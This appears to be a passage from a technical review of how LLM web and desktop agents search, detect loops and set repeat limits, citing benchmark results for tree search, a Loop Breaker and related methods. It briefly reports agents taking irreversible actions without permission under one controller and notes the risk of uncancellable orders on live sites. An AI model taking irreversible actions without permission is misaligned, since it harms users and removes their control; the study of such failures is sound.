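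The researchers set both d and b to 5 and c to 20, and limited the agent to five actions per task. On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks that involve images, tree search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%. A plain agent with 30 actions reached only 19.8%, so trying alternatives helped more than continuing along one path. However, tree search used up to 20 times as many model calls.

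*Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of search more efficient. Its agent divides the task into subtasks and records the actions it has tried on each page. It drops branches that are repetitive or score badly. To return to an earlier state, it loads the nearest saved web address and replays only the actions after that point. With GPT-4o and a budget of 10 exploration steps per task, it completed 35.8% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% for the 2024 method.

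Koh and colleagues varied the depth and branching limits on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, and He and colleagues varied them on WebArena. The third column shows how many states the limits would allow without a budget.

| Depth | Branches | States allowed | Success, 2024 tree search | Success, Branch-and-Browse | Minutes per task, Branch-and-Browse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | – | 24.5% | 23.9% | 8.2 |
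| 1 | 3 | 3 | 26.0% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 32.0% | 31.5% | 10.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 31.5% | 30.9% | 10.7 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 35.0% | 33.7% | 11.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 155 | 35.5% | 34.4% | 11.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,905 | 37.0% | 35.8% | 12.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the first two levels. At depth one, increasing the branches from three to five added about six percentage points in both studies. With five branches, increasing the depth from two to five added about two points, or four tasks in the 2024 test. The search budget explains much of this smaller gain. With five branches, a depth of two already allows 30 states, more than the 20 that the 2024 agent could evaluate in one search, so a higher depth limit let it look further ahead but not at more states.

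Better scoring would have helped more than a deeper tree. Koh and colleagues' agent had a success rate of 37.0% when the model judged each state 20 times. The rate fell to 28.5% with one judgment per state, and rose to 43.5% when the benchmark's own test of success replaced the model's scores.

The strict limits also ended some attempts too early. Success rose from 12.7% to 22.2% on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, but only from 10.2% to 14.9% on tasks that take ten or more. Many of those longer tasks cannot be completed in five actions.

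The tree accounts for only part of Branch-and-Browse's lead over the 2024 method, since the agent reached 23.9% on WebArena with no branching. The agent's speed is also hard to judge, because He et al. counted only successful tasks when they reported that the average time fell from 20.8 minutes to 12.4. They excluded failed runs because these often went into long loops, so the comparison leaves out the runs where a stopping rule could save the most.

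Neither method is safe to use unchanged on a live website. The 2024 agent goes back by resetting the site and repeating its earlier actions, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed. Resetting works on a replica of a shop, but an order placed with a real shop may be impossible to cancel. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that recognises irreversible actions and blocks them during the search.

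An agent can also avoid opening branches it doesn't need. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) separates steps that must all succeed from alternatives where one success is enough. In its example, the agent ranks two recipes almost equally, opens the first, finds it meets the requirement and never opens the second. If both had failed, the agent would have dropped the steps that followed and revised its plan, provided it had revisions left. *TreeFlex* (2026) has no fixed rule for branching. The model chooses which earlier state to continue from, and the search ends when the model accepts a solution or reaches its turn limit.

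### The Loop Breaker

Many agents don't build a tree, but they still need a way out when an action keeps failing. VLAA-GUI, the desktop agent that Han and colleagues built, has a Loop Breaker that runs after every action and keeps two counts:

- n_a is the number of times in the last two steps that the agent took its current action and the screen didn't visibly change.
- n_o is the number of the last three screens, including the current one, that look like the current one.

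The response becomes stronger as the evidence of a loop grows:

1. When n_a reaches 2, the agent must switch to another way of doing the same thing, such as a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut.
2. When n_o reaches 3, it must change its overall strategy, for instance by editing the file with a program instead of through the menus.
3. A separate model call also reads the recent steps and answers "keep" or "switch". After a "switch", the harness bans the repeated action and the agent has to choose another.

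If an agent clicks a button twice and nothing happens, n_a reaches 2 and the agent has to try a keyboard shortcut. If the agent instead moves back and forth between screens A and B, the last three screens are A, B, A, so n_o is 2 by the published formula and never reaches 3. *AndroidDaily* found loops of this kind on phones, and the Loop Breaker can catch them only through the separate model call.

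The Loop Breaker redirects the agent but doesn't end the run. Han and colleagues require separate evidence before the agent may declare a task impossible, so a false alarm only forces the agent to change its method.

| Model and tasks | Step cap | Success without Loop Breaker | Success with Loop Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 50 | 58.90% | 63.14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld | 100 | 66.95% | 68.77% |
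| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 50 | 69.67% | 71.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld | 100 | 71.63% | 71.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Windows | 50 | 52.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Windows | 100 | 55.8% | 61.0% |

With a cap of 100 steps on OSWorld, the Loop Breaker cut the share of steps that Gemini 3 Flash spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8%, and Sonnet 4.6's share from 3.2% to 2.1%. Sonnet 4.6's success rate changed by only 0.04 percentage points at that cap, which is less than one task out of 361. The gains were larger with a cap of 50 steps in all three comparisons, probably because the agent had less time to recover from a loop by itself.

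On 60 OSWorld tasks, adding the Loop Breaker to a basic version of the agent with Gemini 3 Flash reduced the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 14.3, but raised model calls from 28.4 to at least 41.5, because a model has to review every action. Success rose from 65.05% to 69.00%, or about two tasks. The two counts alone need no model calls, so they may be the better choice for a model that rarely loops.

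### How many repeats to allow

Han and colleagues chose the thresholds of two and three by hand and did not test others. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares several values of a limit on a different kind of repetition. Its controller supervises an agent in ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks with tools and a user. At each turn, the controller chooses whether the agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. When the controller makes the same choice k times in a row, it hands control back to the agent for the rest of the task.

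The table shows how the controller changed the benchmark's overall score, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The familiar tasks came from the pool used to develop the controller.

| k | Change on familiar tasks | Change on unseen kinds of task | Decisions overridden on unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.76 | +3.55 | 9.6% |
| 3 | +3.58 | +2.25 | 20.1% |
| 4 | +3.53 | +0.44 | 31.6% |
| 5 | +1.19 | −0.72 | 41.8% |

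Values of two, three and four gave almost the same results on familiar tasks, but only two and three clearly helped on unseen kinds of task. In a separate test on familiar tasks, a controller that never handed back control overrode 93% of the agent's decisions and lowered its score by about seven points.

These numbers measure how long a second program should keep intervening, not how often an agent may click the same button. Much of the benefit of a low k may come from intervening less. The researchers could not show that their controller did better than a fixed schedule of interventions at a similar rate. The controller also increased the number of serious errors, such as irreversible actions without permission, in every test that recorded them.

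### Keeping a record of what the agent has tried

A program can also give the agent a count of its repeats and leave the decision to the model. In *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a line to each prompt stating how often the agent had been in its current state and how often it had taken each action there. They tested this with GPT-4 on the Android Camera app, where it repeated itself most, and report a 27% improvement in success. As they raised the step limit from 5 to 45, success kept improving with the counts, whereas the agent without them explored less effectively. One app chosen for its high rate of repetition is weak evidence for other apps, and GPT-4 is now very old.

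In the broken-tool experiment, agents didn't become more likely to stop as their count of useless results rose, which is a reason for caution. A count of visits may work better because the agent can use it to choose an action it hasn't tried.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Explorer*, take the decision away from the model. Their program tries to reach every part of an app, for example to test it for faults. It marks each possible action as unexplored, explored or ineffective. An action is ineffective if it leaves the screen essentially the same. The program picks an unexplored action at random from the current screen. If none remain there, it picks one from elsewhere and uses a map of earlier moves to find the shortest route to it. It stops when no unexplored actions remain.

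This rule would never end the run if every new message or calendar date counted as a new action. The program therefore treats screens as the same if they differ only in details such as text or scroll position, and a language model groups actions that do the same thing. On a page listing files to import, for example, the program has to import only one. After this grouping, each app had an average of 128 distinct screens, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that the program avoided about 15 redundant actions per screen, or roughly 1,900 per app.

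They gave each method two hours on each of 20 apps and measured the share of the app's main screens that it reached:

| Method | Screens reached | Model cost per app |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Explorer | 64.6% | $0.11 |
| DroidAgent | 60.1% | $16.31 |
| GPTDroid | 28.6% | $1.07 |
| People | 66.7% | – |

LLM-Explorer is cheap partly because it avoids repeated actions and partly because it uses a language model only to group actions and to write text for input boxes. DroidAgent and GPTDroid use a model to choose the actions.

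The record of explored actions can make exploration end too early. If the model wrongly groups two buttons that do different things, the program tries one and never presses the other. An agent with a task to complete can't treat every explored action as finished. It may have to press "Save" again after each change, so its record has to include what has changed since the last press.

### Page limits for simulated users

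A limit on unsuitable pages matters most when something in the prompt encourages the agent to continue. Developers of recommendation systems sometimes test them on simulated users, which are language models playing a person browsing a list. Each has a description of its tastes and an "activity" trait that should affect only how long it browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a high activity setting also made simulated users accept items that didn't suit them.

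Each simulated user saw 20 items across five pages, with the best matches first. In the hardest test, only two of the 20 items suited the user. The table shows the results for film recommendations with two existing simulators.

| Simulator | Activity | Pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Rec | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| Agent4Rec | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |
| SimUSER | Low | 2.02 | 3.89 |
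| SimUSER | High | 4.99 | 6.03 |

Highly active simulated users in SimUSER viewed nearly every page and reported greater satisfaction, although nothing after the first page suited them. By contrast, more active real users in the film data gave lower ratings on average.

The remedy compares each page with the user's own history. The program calculates how well items in past sessions matched the user's favourite categories, then labels each new page as above, near or below that standard. After two pages in a row below the standard, the user must leave, whatever its activity setting. After a page above the standard, the user always views one more page, because users with low activity often left while suitable items remained.

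If two of the 20 items were suitable, the second and third pages would normally both fall below the standard, so the user would leave after page three instead of page five. When Kim and colleagues tested the rule with half of the items suitable, highly active users browsed the poor pages less, and some of the visits that had ended too soon became longer.

An instruction to be thorough could have a similar effect on a search agent, although this experiment didn't test one. The agent might keep opening pages because it was told to be thorough, even if it can tell that the pages are poor.

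### Whether thresholds transfer

The Loop Breaker helped on both Linux and Windows with the same thresholds of two and three, so a repeat limit can work beyond the system it was written for. Those thresholds may not be the best choices on either system.

The page rule needed different settings for each type of product, although the limit of two poor pages stayed the same. For films, a page counted as poor if its match was less than 0.7 times the user's usual level. For music CDs, the cutoff was 0.3, and a page at 0.5 or higher counted as above the standard. A page at 0.6 would therefore count against the user's patience in the film test but extend the visit in the CD test.

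The right repeat limit also depends on the model. In *OSWorld-Pro*, 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. If failures were independent, two in a row would happen 37% of the time for Minimax M3 and 0.6% of the time for Opus 4.8. Two failed clicks by Opus 4.8 would be strong evidence that the button doesn't work, while for Minimax M3 they would often mean only that the model had missed. Real failures aren't independent, since a model that misjudges a button's position once will probably do so again, but the difference between the models is large.

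The right number also depends on what happens when the agent reaches the limit. Two failures may be enough to make an agent try a menu instead of a shortcut, because it can return to the shortcut later. Ending the run after two failures would be much riskier. Even the rule that ended a run after five "useless" judgments stopped some agents just before their search tool recovered.
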